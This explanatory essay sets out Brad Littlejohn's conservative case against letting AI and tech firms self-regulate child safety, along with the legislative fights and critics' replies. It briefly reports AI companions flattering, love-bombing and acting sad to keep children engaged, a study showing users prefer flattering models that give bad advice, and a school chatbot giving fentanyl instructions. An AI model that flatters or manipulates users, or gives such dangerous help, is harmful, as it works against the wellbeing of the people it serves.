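# Brad Littlejohn's argument against trusting AI and tech firms to self-regulate

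## Who is Brad Littlejohn, and what dispute is he part of?

Brad Littlejohn is an American Protestant scholar who writes on Christian ethics, political theology and the regulation of digital technology. He is director of programs and education at American Compass, a conservative think tank sceptical of free-market orthodoxy. He is also a board member and coalitions adviser of the Digital Childhood Institute, which campaigns for child safety online. He argues that firms which profit from attention and personal data have strong reasons to exploit children, and that neither competition nor voluntary promises will remove those reasons. Companies, he says, tend to make such promises when legislation is already near. He therefore wants government to set binding terms for products that reach minors, based primarily on parental consent. He does not reject artificial intelligence, but thinks politics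 can and should steer it.

Littlejohn argues against self-regulation, in which companies set and enforce their own safety rules through pledges, terms of service or industry codes, without any law compelling them. In a 2026 policy paper for American Compass, he wrote that companies wanting to police themselves must first "demonstrate an affirmative interest in doing so". Self-regulation has serious defenders. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington, advises lawmakers to encourage industry best practices and not to require age checks for all users or ban chatbots for all minors. It also recommends requiring companies to disclose paid content, so the dispute is often more about how much law there should be than whether there should be any.

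### A theologian in technology policy

Littlejohn came to the subject from Reformation history. He holds a doctorate from the University of Edinburgh. He founded the Davenant Institute, which promotes the study of older Protestant theology, and was its president for ten years. From 2022 to 2025 he was a fellow of the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a Washington think tank that applies religious moral traditions to public policy. According to an EPPC mailing, his books include *The Peril and Promise of Christian Liberty* and *The Two Kingdoms*, and he has written articles on subjects ranging from property rights to the "moral architecture of digital technology".

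The think tank EPPC's page *Brad Littlejohn* lists the retrieval of a Protestant natural law ethic among his interests. Natural law is the view that people can know right and wrong, and the purposes of law, by reasoning from what human beings are and what makes them flourish. The related idea of the common good refers to the conditions that let a whole community and its members flourish, as distinct from the sum of satisfied individual preferences. Both ideas give technology policy a standard other than demand. For example, a natural law thinker will ask how an app that children love affects their growth into adults, while someone who counts only satisfied preferences may find little wrong with it.

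By 2024 he was applying that standard to phones and chatbots. He helped Clare Morell, a colleague at EPPC, with a memo on getting phones out of schools, and that June he wrote a column for WORLD, an evangelical news magazine, arguing that relationships with AI chatbots offer only an illusion of power and freedom. He does not oppose business in general, however. In a review for Mere Orthodoxy, a Christian magazine, he welcomed *Tyranny, Inc.*, Sohrab Ahmari's attack on private corporate power, as a corrective to false ideas on the right, but feared that its remedy might be as bad as the problem.

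### "A Future for the Family"

On 29 January 2025, nine days after Donald Trump's second inauguration, the religious journal *First Things* published a statement titled "A Future for the Family: A New Technology Agenda for the Right". Littlejohn wrote it with Morell, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, Emma Waters of the Heritage Foundation, and Jon Askonas, a political scientist at the Catholic University of America. The Institute for Family Studies' press release, *A New Pro-Family Tech Agenda for the Right* (2025), names 27 other signatories, including Kevin Roberts, president of Heritage; Robert P. George, the Princeton legal philosopher; Albert Mohler, president of the Southern Baptist Theological Seminary; and Oren Cass, founder of American Compass, where Littlejohn now works.

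In *A Future for the Family*, Toscano, Littlejohn and colleagues (2025) start from the claim that technology is meant to empower the human person but too easily hinders human flourishing when nobody governs it. They write that conservatives must "welcome dynamic innovation" while opposing the deployment of technologies that undermine human goods. They want policy to make the family "a primary constituency of technological advancement", and they hope for a "re-functionalized household", which seems to mean a home that regains some of the work and purpose that machines and institutions have taken from it. They then offer lawmakers ten principles, on matters including health care, sexuality, schooling, smartphone design and industrial work. Conservatives had fought over many of these issues one at a time, and the statement deliberately presents them as symptoms of a single problem.

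In *The family and technology*, Littlejohn (2025) explained how this differed from earlier conservative campaigns, which had attacked content (unwholesome television in the 1980s, online pornography from the 2000s, and "woke" influencers in the 2010s) and mostly ignored the screens themselves. He holds that the form of a technology shapes its users as much as its content does, and that digital media weaken people's sense of connection to their bodies and their neighbours. If he is right, removing the worst material from a platform will leave much of the damage in place, so legislators have to look at how the product works.

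The press release supports the statement with a 2024 Ipsos survey in which 70% of American parents called it "overwhelming" to raise a child in the current age of technology. The survey is evidence of worry, but it does not measure harm or show whether law or better products would relieve the worry sooner.

The statement was also a political offer. Trump's coalition had brought together pro-family conservatives and technology interests, and Littlejohn and his co-authors wanted the two groups to govern together. The press release lists no head of a technology company among the signatories, but something like a reply came within weeks. As The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance* recounts, Katherine Boyle, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave a talk in February 2025 proposing a "tech–family alliance". Boyle argued that technology could make it easier to work from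 home and cheaper to educate children, with a patient AI tutor for every child, and saw uncontrolled state power as the two sides' common enemy. Littlejohn and his co-authors also wanted to help families, but they were asking the state to govern technology on the family's behalf.

### Social conservatives and technology libertarians

That disagreement also divides the wider American right. It sets social conservatives, who care most about family, faith and settled communities, against the "Tech Right", a looser group of investors, founders and libertarians. The Tech Right's guiding idea is permissionless innovation, the policy of letting people launch new technologies without prior approval and dealing with harms afterwards. *Beyond Safetyism*, an August 2025 essay in American Affairs, describes the Trump coalition as a "shotgun marriage" between social conservatives, who value stability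 and order, and the Tech Right, which values dynamism.

Permissionless innovation has a stronger case than its opponents sometimes allow, because officials can seldom foresee what a new product will be good for, and requiring approval first may prevent benefits nobody has yet thought of. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups fighting over AI policy, the Tech Right also believes that AI will bring abundance and that regulation entrenches established firms and helps China. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute gives the opposing conservative view in *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He argues that markets depend on rules, that conservatives have always legislated to protect what they value, and that regulating social media late let harms and market power become nearly irreversible.

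Not everyone fits one camp. The American Conservative's *The Right Needs AI Realism* observes that the "coalition lines are not clean" and that parts of the right speak the language of founders and acceleration. Askonas, one of Littlejohn's four co-authors, is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with close ties to the technology world.

Littlejohn's place in the division is clearest in his response to Vice President J.D. Vance's speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and many commentators heard a call for deregulation. In *An America First agenda for AI?*, published in WORLD, Littlejohn heard a distinction between bad regulation and good. Vance objected to rules that coddled consumers or controlled information, but promised policies to make workers more productive. Littlejohn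 pointed out that such policies require regulation, because government would have to close off uses of AI that simply destroy jobs and direct innovation toward uses that draw on human skill. He does not explain how officials would tell these uses apart in advance, and a defender of permissionless innovation would press him on this.

Littlejohn wanted Vance to go further in two respects. First, he wrote that a policy that treats adults as grown-ups must still distinguish a 30-year-old programmer who uses ChatGPT to help write code from a 12-year-old who uses it to do his homework. Second, he wanted Vance to make clear whether American dominance in AI was a national security aim or a commercial one. He took the comparison with the nuclear arms race seriously and accepted that too much worrying about safety could let a rival get ahead. But he noted that Washington had tightly controlled even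 private nuclear power stations, whereas companies were now spreading AI through the economy in a "breakneck competition for windfall profits". He argued that a true America First policy would put the national interest above the market's.

### The ten-year ban and what followed

The division became a legislative fight in the spring of 2025, when House Republicans passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, containing a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. According to *Beyond Safetyism*, the moratorium would have nullified existing state laws as well as preventing new ones. When federal law overrides state law on the same subject, it is called pre-emption. Supporters usually argue that fifty sets of rules burden companies that sell nationally, but the moratorium would have removed the states' rules without replacing them with federal ones.

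In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf describes how the moratorium failed. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas strongly backed it. An unusual alliance of Democrats, union leaders, religious conservatives and populists such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, opposed it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the provision. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, feared the moratorium would undo a child-protection law her legislature had just passed. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders sent congressional leaders a letter of protest that 16 other governors signed. In *An addicting, isolating fantasy*, published in WORLD, Morell called the moratorium a current concern and urged government to use age restrictions to keep AI chatbots out of childhood.

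Cruz negotiated a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some kinds of law. It collapsed after Bannon and others protested to Blackburn's office. Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell then moved to strike the moratorium, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to one. The margin overstates how strongly senators opposed the moratorium, because by then, one lobbyist told Woolf, everyone had realised that it didn't have enough votes to pass. Not all the opponents shared Littlejohn's reasons. Greene called the ban a violation of states' rights, which someone could believe even if they thought every state AI law was a mistake.

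In WORLD's *The right’s looming war over AI*, Littlejohn described how the two camps met a few blocks apart in Washington in September. Technology executives dined with Trump at the White House, where Meta's Mark Zuckerberg sat beside him. Earlier that day, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who had led Republican resistance to the moratorium, attacked the AI companies at the National Conservatism Conference, an annual gathering of the nationalist and religious right. Another speaker called AI developers "traitors to our nation".

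Littlejohn admired Hawley's speech but distanced himself from the harshest rhetoric. He wrote that one may denounce a business model or an ideology without denouncing "a technology as such". He rejected the cliché that AI is just a tool, calling it a technology that people "still (for now) have power to steer", and argued that choosing a direction and keeping to it is a task for politics. He also relayed a proposal from Toscano, who drew on the economic historian Karl Polanyi's idea of a "double movement", in which market forces treat people as instruments and society mobilises to defend itself. Toscano wanted the administration to bring both sides into government and let them negotiate, a reformist approach that assumes the technology will continue to develop.

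The administration continued its campaign against state AI laws in December 2025, when Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court. In March 2026 the White House published a policy framework that called on Congress to "protect children" and "empower parents", according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in Education*. But *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, published that summer, concluded that pro-family AI policy was "mostly off the table" in practice and that the alliance was dead. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, contends that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws. It has contested every federal pre-emption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

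Congress tried again on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it offered something in exchange for pre-emption. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the 269-page Great American AI Act would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. The pre-emption would last three years and, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), cover state laws related to AI development. Much would depend on how courts read "related to AI development", because the laws Littlejohn cares about mostly govern how products reach children. House Democrats rejected the draft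 within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also opposed it.

Both sides then tried to win over voters. Public First Action, a group that favours AI safeguards, began a $15 million campaign among Republicans and conservatives in July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Trump meanwhile "largely waved aside AI concerns as fearmongering" (Hallas, 2026, *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*). By Gage's count, political committees focused on AI had spent $72.3 million on the midterm elections by 6 November, with $27.9 million from the Tech Right and the rest from its opponents. All 11 candidates whom the populist critics of AI had targeted lost, though some might have lost anyway in a year that went well for Democrats.

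Congress has still not settled the matter. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections but thinks a federal standard has become possible. Littlejohn asks Congress for several national rules himself, so he would not object to a federal standard as such. His argument implies judging it by whether it imposes obligations on the companies or only exempts them from state laws.

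## Why does he think the market will not protect children?

Two days before "A Future for the Family" appeared, three of its authors, Littlejohn, Morell and Waters, published a longer essay on the same theme, *Stop Hacking Humans* (2025), in The New Atlantis. They ask why companies earn so much from products that leave their customers worse off. Their answer starts with human nature and ends with market failure, the economist's term for cases where free exchange predictably produces a bad result.

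### Why demand does not prove benefit

The authors share the natural law premise that human beings have a nature, and they warn that technology cannot easily bypass it without doing harm. A strong desire for food, sex or fame can override a person's judgment, so a company can fully satisfy its customers and still harm them. They give the example of a nine-year-old who would enjoy M&Ms for breakfast more than scrambled eggs.

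The essay opens with the harsher case of OnlyFans, a British subscription site. Its numbers of users and creators each rose by 75% between March and April 2020, when social distancing had closed the pornography studios. In 2021 the company announced a ban on pornography after its banks withdrew their services, then dropped the ban six days later because creators revolted. The authors present this as the market working exactly as the textbook describes while ruining the people it serves. The episode is a little more mixed than that, since the banks were market actors too, and their withdrawal pushed the company towards restraint.

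That demand does not prove benefit is hard to dispute, but it does not prove harm either. Someone still has to show which products do damage, and the authors offer the idea of a "hack" for this purpose. A hack, in their sense, has four features. Littlejohn and Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance describe AI companions, chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner, in similar terms in the Institute for Family Studies' *AI Protections for Minors Will Help Us Beat China*, and the four features fit as follows:

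1. A hack discerns a real human desire. Companions appeal to the wish for company and affirmation, which is especially strong in adolescence.
2. It identifies a technique that could meet the desire. A companion replies at any hour, with what Littlejohn and Hiner call flattery, "faux empathy" and "love-bombing".
3. It bypasses ordinary human functions. The teenager no longer has to read a face, put up with a friend's moods or patch up a quarrel.
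4. It is pleasurable and profitable in the short term but threatens the health of the individual and society in the long term. Littlejohn and Hiner predict that dependent children will lose the ability to communicate, regulate their emotions and think critically.

The first three features also fit a pocket calculator, which spares its owner mental arithmetic. The test therefore depends on the fourth to separate harmful products from harmless ones, and the fourth is a claim about long-term effects that needs evidence. *Stop Hacking Humans* accepts that some shortcuts are harmless, such as a painkiller during recovery or a video call with grandparents until the next visit. For AI companions, there is still little long-term evidence. Littlejohn relies largely on reported cases, some of them suicides, while ITIF calls the effects under-researched. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues in *On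 AI and Children* (2026) that it is probably healthy for a child to talk through trouble at school with a language model. *Stop Hacking Humans* also counts IVF and hormonal birth control as hacks, and readers who disagree may doubt that its test reliably identifies harm.

### Who bears the cost

The authors do not call for regulating M&Ms, because few people binge on them. They think addictive products are different, because the pleasure overwhelms the buyer's judgment and the seller can profit from that. They classify addiction as an externality, a harm to someone who never agreed to bear it. Air pollution harms the public, while addiction harms the buyer's future self, so they adopt the term "intrapersonal externality." This stretches the concept, since a future self is not a stranger, and a libertarian can say that an adult who regrets a choice still made it. But that reply is much weaker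 when the buyer is 12, because hardly anyone believes a 12-year-old can consent on behalf of the adult he will become.

ITIF rejects the premise that chatbots are addictive. It says "addiction" is not an accurate medical term for chatbot use, and that the comparison with tobacco fails because every cigarette contains the same dangerous compounds while chatbots differ from one another. But it accepts that loot boxes, daily log-in requirements and timed rewards exploit children's inability to understand that someone is manipulating them. That concession is nearly enough to support Littlejohn's argument, because if a design works by exploiting what a child doesn't understand, the child's continued use is weak evidence that the product serves the child's interests, whether or not "addiction" is the right medical term.

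The second market failure is information asymmetry, in which one party to a bargain knows something important that the other doesn't, as when a seller overcharges for a used car he knows will soon break down. Littlejohn and his co-authors discuss the problem mainly in medicine, where professional norms have traditionally stopped doctors from exploiting their patients' ignorance. Digital companies can know a great deal about a child that his parents don't. In his 2026 policy paper for American Compass, Littlejohn cites congressional testimony by Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director. She said the company tracked when teenage girls deleted selfies so that it could show them ads for beauty products. A parent deciding whether to allow the app could hardly have taken that into account.

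*Stop Hacking Humans* adds that an economy of hacks earns money twice, from the harm and then from its cure. People buy junk food and then Ozempic, or use apps that make them anxious and then pay for therapy. This is a good reason not to measure welfare by total spending, but a weaker explanation of why any particular company causes harm, because the firm that sells the harm seldom sells the cure. Schools may be an exception. *Beyond Safetyism*, the American Affairs essay, accuses technology companies of distracting a generation of students and then marketing AI to school administrators as the remedy.

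### The interface and the model

*Beyond Safetyism* also distinguishes what an AI model can do from how it presents itself. A superintelligent system could take commands through a text-only screen like that of MS-DOS and speak, if at all, in the clipped tones of C-3PO. Companies instead compete to make their products sound human. The essay attributes this to the attention economy, in which businesses make money by holding users' attention and collecting their data. On this view, most of the risk to children comes from the friendly interface, so a company could remove much of the danger without making its models worse at diagnosing disease or designing reactors.

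The distinction works well for emotional dependence but less well for schoolwork. The essay suggests that students do not realise they are cheating because asking ChatGPT for help feels like asking a friend, but a program with no personality could still write their papers for them.

The claim about incentives depends on how a company makes its money. A company funded by advertising gains from every extra minute of use. One that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing behind each reply, so it wants customers to renew but has less reason to want them to linger. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* puts companions in the first group, saying they "operate on an engagement model". Ball thinks the comparison with social media is misleading because a feed supplies content to a passive viewer, while a chatbot waits for the user to type. That is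 true of a general assistant but less so of a companion that acts sad when its user has not logged in that day, an example that ITIF itself gives.

### What a million teenagers are worth

In his 2026 paper, Littlejohn quantifies the incentive, writing that Instagram has estimated the lifetime value of each teenage user at $270. He takes this number from a report by WXYZ, a Detroit television station, on the March 2026 social media addiction trial in which a jury found Meta and YouTube liable. He does not say whether the figure refers to revenue or profit, or how many years it covers.

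Suppose, purely for illustration, that Instagram chose on its own to exclude one million teenagers. At $270 each, it would give up $270 million. Many of the teenagers would move to a rival app, which would earn much of that money, and those children would be no safer. If every platform had to exclude them, Instagram would still lose the $270 million, but no competitor would profit from the exclusion.

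The sum is small for Meta, which takes in well over $100 billion a year. The company could afford to act alone, so the example shows only that doing so would cost it money and might achieve little. Lawsuits could make a safer product the more profitable one. If keeping those million teenagers led to 100 court judgments averaging $2.7 million each, the judgments would wipe out the whole gain.

### Schools and the evidence on screens

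In *Teaching to the Tech*, an American Compass paper on AI in schools, Littlejohn says education is "doomed to market failure". Markets cater to customers' existing preferences, but a teacher's job is to resist those preferences and change them, so that a child comes to like what he ought to like. Littlejohn expects companies selling to a mass market to maximise engagement through customisation and games, which may be very profitable without producing successful learners.

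In *Call the Midwife*, a contribution to a symposium on AI in the classroom, Littlejohn responds to Christos Makridis's proposal for AI tutors that would build "intellectual tenacity". He argues that most pupils would give up in tears if a machine simply kept telling them to try harder, so designers would make it charming. Children would then begin to want to please it, which he considers unhealthy. He thinks a better AI tutor would leave pupils to invest their feelings in teachers and classmates, but that it would not be very engaging and so presumably not very profitable.

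That last step assumes that revenue rises with time spent on the device. But parents and schools pay for education, and they can choose dull products that work. Littlejohn's paper mentions that elite private schools often advertise their screen-free policies, which suggests that the market does supply what he recommends, for families who can afford it. His argument is stronger for public schools, where an administrator with a tight budget buys the product and a child uses it.

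Littlejohn thinks the last wave of EdTech (digital products sold to schools for teaching and assessment) supports his argument. By 2013 Apple was selling $1 billion of it a quarter, and by 2020 schools around the world were using 40 million Chromebooks. American reading and mathematics scores fell during the same period, and in 2024 a third of eighth graders read at a "below basic" level. He concedes that this "does not demonstrate causation", but says numerous studies have found a compelling link.

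Two of the studies he cites compare groups of students who may have differed to begin with, so they don't show what would happen if a school stopped using computers. A 2015 review by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that students who used computers very frequently at school did "a lot worse" in most subjects. Littlejohn leaves out the review's finding that moderate users did somewhat better than students who rarely used computers. Together, these results are stronger evidence against overuse than against computers themselves. He also cites a 2019 Reboot Foundation memo on American national test data. Students who used a computer for English for less than half an hour a day scored 23 points higher in reading than those who used one for four hours or more. But schools may give some students more computer practice because they read poorly, and four hours of English on a computer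 would fill most of a school day.

Better evidence comes from J-PAL, a research centre specialising in randomised trials. Its 2019 review of 126 studies found that expanding access to computers does not improve grades or test scores, but that software that lets students develop particular skills at their own pace shows "enormous promise", especially in mathematics. Littlejohn, to his credit, reports both findings. Together they suggest that schools spent a lot on computer access when they should have focused on this kind of software, which is a narrower complaint than that the market must fail in education.

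More recent trials of AI tutors also suggest that a tutor's design strongly affects learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, some of whom used GPT-4 to practise mathematics. An ordinary chat version raised practice scores by 48%, but once students lost access, they scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. A second version, which gave hints instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127% and largely removed the later loss. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) found that Harvard undergraduates learned more physics in less time from a purpose-built AI tutor than in a well-taught class, though undergraduates are a poor guide to how ten-year-olds would learn from one. Both results fit Littlejohn's wish for tutors that question pupils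 instead of answering them. However, researchers designed the successful tutor in both trials, so the results do not show whether companies competing for school contracts would build the same thing.

### The case for parents and markets

Defenders of markets answer much of this, though they address the general position and do not name Littlejohn. In the Washington Examiner's *False GUARD* (2026), Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute objects that a federal ban on AI companions for minors would take the decision away from the parent, "the person who actually knows the child". ITIF argues that a feature harmful to one child may help another, so adjustable controls will serve families better than a single rule. According to the Pelican Institute's *Age Verification Comes for Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI and Meta already let parents link their accounts to their children's and restrict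 content. The R Street Institute's *Beyond the Screen* warns that banning chatbots for minors would widen achievement gaps, whereas Littlejohn fears that more classroom screens will widen them.

Barkley shows good parental judgment by screening his three children's apps and using chatbots only alongside them. But few parents can supervise so closely, and those who can't must rely on what companies choose to tell them.

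Competition might make such vigilance less necessary. Barkley cites KORA, a test of how safely AI models treat children, on which ChatGPT's score rose from 37% for a model released in May 2024 to 71% for one released in March 2026. The scores do not show what caused the improvement. Ball gives the courts much of the credit. He argues that lawsuits over teenage suicides led OpenAI to introduce age detection, parental controls and content limits without any new statute. As in the Instagram example, enough judgments make safety profitable. But lawsuits begin only after a child has been harmed, and Ball admits that they work best when the harm is tangible, usually physical. A teenager who slowly loses the habit of making friends would struggle to win damages. Ball favours a simple law that would hold large AI companies to similar safeguards.

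ITIF puts more trust in what users choose. When Meta let people switch to a chronological feed in 2023, many preferred the algorithmic one. ITIF also cites a study in *Science* which found that users prefer AI models that flatter and agree with them, even when the models give bad advice. ITIF concludes that removing the flattery would take away much of what draws people to chatbots. Littlejohn could cite the same study to support his central premise, since it found that people prefer something that serves them badly.

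One objection is that regulators may do worse than markets, even when markets fail. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told a House subcommittee in 2025 that light regulation had helped build a digital economy with over $4 trillion in gross output and 8.9 million jobs in 2022. He said that state and federal lawmakers had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in less than five months, and that a founder working in a garage could face hundreds of conflicting definitions and requirements. He argued that existing law on deceptive practices and defective products already covers harms from AI. He did not discuss children in his testimony, and his output figures cannot rebut Littlejohn's complaint that an unhealthy society may produce more output.

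Ball gives the example of a parent who uses ChatGPT's controls to block help with homework. The child switches to a foreign website running an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The child now has fewer safeguards, may see manipulative advertising and still isn't doing the homework. Ball presents this as a drawback of legislation, but a child could evade voluntary controls in the same way, so it is also a problem for those who would leave the matter to parents.

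The deepest disagreement is about who should decide what is good for people. Stephanie Slade, managing editor of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argued in an American Compass podcast with Oren Cass that individual freedom is part of the common good. She said government should protect people from aggression, coercion and fraud, and leave families and communities to pursue virtue voluntarily. If the state imposes a vision of society, she argued, "somebody has to come up with what that vision is", and officials often do badly even at tasks that, in economic theory, they should do well. Littlejohn can answer part of this objection by pointing to harms that people of almost any creed would recognise, such as self-harm or lost sleep. His case is harder to make when only people who share his view of human nature would consider a product harmful.

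## Why does he distrust companies' voluntary commitments?

Littlejohn gives little weight to companies' promises to protect children when the market does not reward them for doing so. He mostly cites cases in which a company had a rule, or the means to make one work, and did not use it.

### Rules without enforcement

The clearest example is in *Beyond Safetyism*, an August 2025 American Affairs essay whose argument closely matches that of his signed papers. OpenAI's help page stated at the time that ChatGPT was not meant for children under 13, and added that "we require that children ages 13 to 18 obtain parental consent". Yet signing up took about twenty seconds, and OpenAI never verified a user's age or contacted a parent. *Beyond Safetyism* reports the same lack of enforcement at the other leading AI companies and calls on lawmakers to make companies enforce their stated age limits.

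This argument holds the company to a standard that the company itself wrote, so it doesn't depend on a theory of human nature. Littlejohn overstates it slightly when he claims that companies call their own products unsafe for anyone under 18. OpenAI's rule allowed 13-year-olds to use its product if a parent agreed, and what was missing was the parent's agreement.

OpenAI has since started estimating users' ages. According to ITIF, a system introduced in 2026 uses signals such as how long an account has existed and what hours its owner is active. Users who are probably minors get a version of ChatGPT with content filters, and adults misjudged by the system can prove their age with a selfie. This goes much further than a line on a help page, but estimating a child's age is not the same as getting a parent's consent.

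According to the American Affairs essay, Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to children's accounts through a Windows update in 2025 without informing parents who used its Family Safety controls. Those parents had already done what advocates of parental control recommend. The episode is therefore a reason not to rely on such controls alone, since they protect a child only if the company applies them to its new features.

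In his 2026 brief for American Compass, Littlejohn criticizes how online platforms have long handled age checks. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) bars companies from collecting personal data on children under 13 without a parent's consent, but generally only if they have "actual knowledge" of the child's age. Most platforms comply by asking for a date of birth and accepting the answer, so a ten-year-old can get in by entering a false one. Littlejohn finds this disingenuous because many of the same platforms infer their users' ages well enough to target advertisements at them.

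But COPPA is a statute, so the birth-date box is not really a failure of self-regulation. Companies did the minimum the law required, which was very little. A defender of voluntary measures could fairly reply that legislation produced this empty formality.

Until early 2026, Littlejohn writes, Google emailed children when they turned 13, offering them sole charge of their accounts and the chance to switch off their parents' controls. COPPA's protection stops at 13, but the law doesn't require companies to encourage children to drop their parents' supervision. Google has now ended the practice without any new federal law, but only after Utah, Texas and Louisiana had passed laws requiring parental consent for app downloads. It could have been preparing for regulation or responding to criticism.

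Littlejohn's brief has a stronger example than the birth-date box. Apple and Google already keep age data and family accounts so that parents can control what children buy inside apps. He traces this to a consent decree the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtained in 2014. The companies accept parental control over purchases but resist extending it to downloads, arguing that getting a free app is not a commercial transaction.

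### The White House pledge

Some commitments are weak because they don't restrain the companies that make them. After President Trump signed an executive order on AI education in April 2025, the White House invited companies to sign a "Pledge to America's Youth". Signatories promised resources to interest children in AI early, teach them to use it and train their teachers. In *Teaching to the Tech*, his 2025 paper for American Compass, Littlejohn counted 139 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Roblox, Zoom and the industry lobby groups NetChoice and TechNet. He called the result a "publicly funded trade show".

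Littlejohn objects that the companies that signed the pledge have a conflict of interest. A company that offers free training also gains an introduction to the administrator who buys software. He does not accuse the signatories of breaking the pledge, and selling to schools would hardly break it, since supplying schools is close to what they promised. He recalls that technology companies once donated devices to school districts, which he thinks secured a market for products that were otherwise unsuccessful. He names the iPad and the Chromebook, but he is wrong about the iPad, which sold very well outside schools.

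Littlejohn has better evidence that companies were not ready to supply classrooms safely. He cites a May 2025 *Forbes* investigation which found that SchoolGPT, a study assistant from KnowUnity, gave step-by-step instructions for making fentanyl. A competing product from CourseHero gave advice on date-rape drugs. He also dismisses OpenAI's "Study Mode", which the company presented as a way to lead students through a problem step by step, saying that early tests suggest it is "still little more than a plagiarism machine". Companies can fix individual products quickly, but the pledge, as he describes it, gave no one the job of checking whether they had.

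### The Parents Over Platforms Act

Littlejohn also distrusts legislation that he thinks would write voluntary compliance into law. In December 2025, Representatives Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Parents Over Platforms Act. Apple and Google support it as an alternative to the stricter App Store Accountability Act, which Littlejohn favours. In his American Compass brief, he urges Congress to reject the Parents Over Platforms Act because it replaces "almost all the mandatory requirements" of the stricter bill with self-regulation and treats a child's self-reported age as verified.

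The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Parents Over Platforms Act* (2025) bears him out in part:

| Subject | What the bill requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out a user's age | App stores must ask for it when someone opens an account | Stores may check the answer, but need not |
| Passing the age on | Stores must offer an "age signal" to apps that treat adults and minors differently | The signal goes out only if the user or a parent agrees |
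| Parental control | Stores must let parents block those apps | Parents need not approve each download |
| Duties of apps | Apps must make reasonable efforts to tell minors from adults | For most apps, relying on the store's signal is effort enough |
| Advertising | Apps may not target minors using their activity on unrelated sites and apps | Apps may still target them using activity within the developer's own apps |

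If a 12-year-old opens an app store account and declares that he is 19, the store may accept this and, with his agreement, signal to a social media app that he is an adult. Using that signal counts as a "commercially reasonable effort" by the app to learn his age. If he then comes to harm, the store can plead good faith and the app reasonable effort. However, an app may not wilfully disregard other information about a user's age, and an app legally restricted to adults, such as a pornography app, cannot rely on an adult signal alone.

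Littlejohn is therefore right that the bill lets stores rely on self-reported age. He goes too far when he calls compliance "essentially voluntary", because the bill imposes duties on apps and the FTC could punish those that ignored them. But most of these duties depend on knowing who is a minor, and they apply only to apps that treat adults and minors differently or are meant for adults alone. A platform could escape them by treating everyone the same, as the Age Verification Providers Association's *The “Parents Over Platforms Act” Has Gotten Its Name Backwards* (2026) points out. The association's members sell age checks and would profit from a stricter law, but anyone can confirm the point from the bill's definitions.

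Auchincloss responds to the concern about self-reported ages in an article his office published in March (Office of Rep. Jake Auchincloss, 2026). He explains that a parent sets up the store account for a child's phone and enters the child's age range, which apps must then respect. This would work well for a young child whose parents set up his first phone, but the bill allows stores to get a child's age from a parent without requiring it. The Senate sponsors' summary also overstates what the bill requires. According to the Office of Sen. Jerry Moran's *Sens. Moran, Rosen Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Equip Parents with Tools*, stores would have to run "age-assurance processes to determine users' ages". Under the U.S. Senate's *Parents Over Platforms Act* (2026), as in the House version, stores must ask for users' ages but may choose whether to verify them.

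Supporters have a stronger argument about privacy and cost. Biometric Update reported that Kareem Ghanem, a Google policy director, wanted app stores to send age information only to developers who need it. A calculator app, for example, doesn't need to know a child's age. The Association for Competitive Technology, a trade group for app developers, contends that universal age verification would crush small developers and compromise consumers' data. Littlejohn replies that stores already hold most of the necessary data, and he wants parents to approve the contract a child enters into, however harmless the app.

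Companies on both sides of the dispute have a commercial interest in it. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that Apple and Google have spent millions on lobbying efforts that include this bill, and that ACT gets substantial funding from Apple. Meta backs the App Store Accountability Act, which would put most of the work on Apple and Google. Everett (2026) reports in *Apple and Google’s trade group sued Marshall over Meta-backed app store law* that the two companies' trade group has sued Alabama's attorney general over a state law that takes effect in January 2027. Each company prefers the law that burdens another company. If Apple's support counts as evidence against one bill, Meta's should count against the other, and it is safer to judge both by their terms.

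On those terms, the most serious objection may be that the bill would pre-empt any state law "related to" its provisions. A federal rule that lets app stores accept the age a child gives could then replace state rules that do not. Swarztrauber adds in *Congress Can Hold App Stores Accountable* that relying on self-declared age is what made COPPA ineffective. He works at the Foundation for American Innovation, as Askonas does, so the criticism does not come only from opponents of the technology industry.

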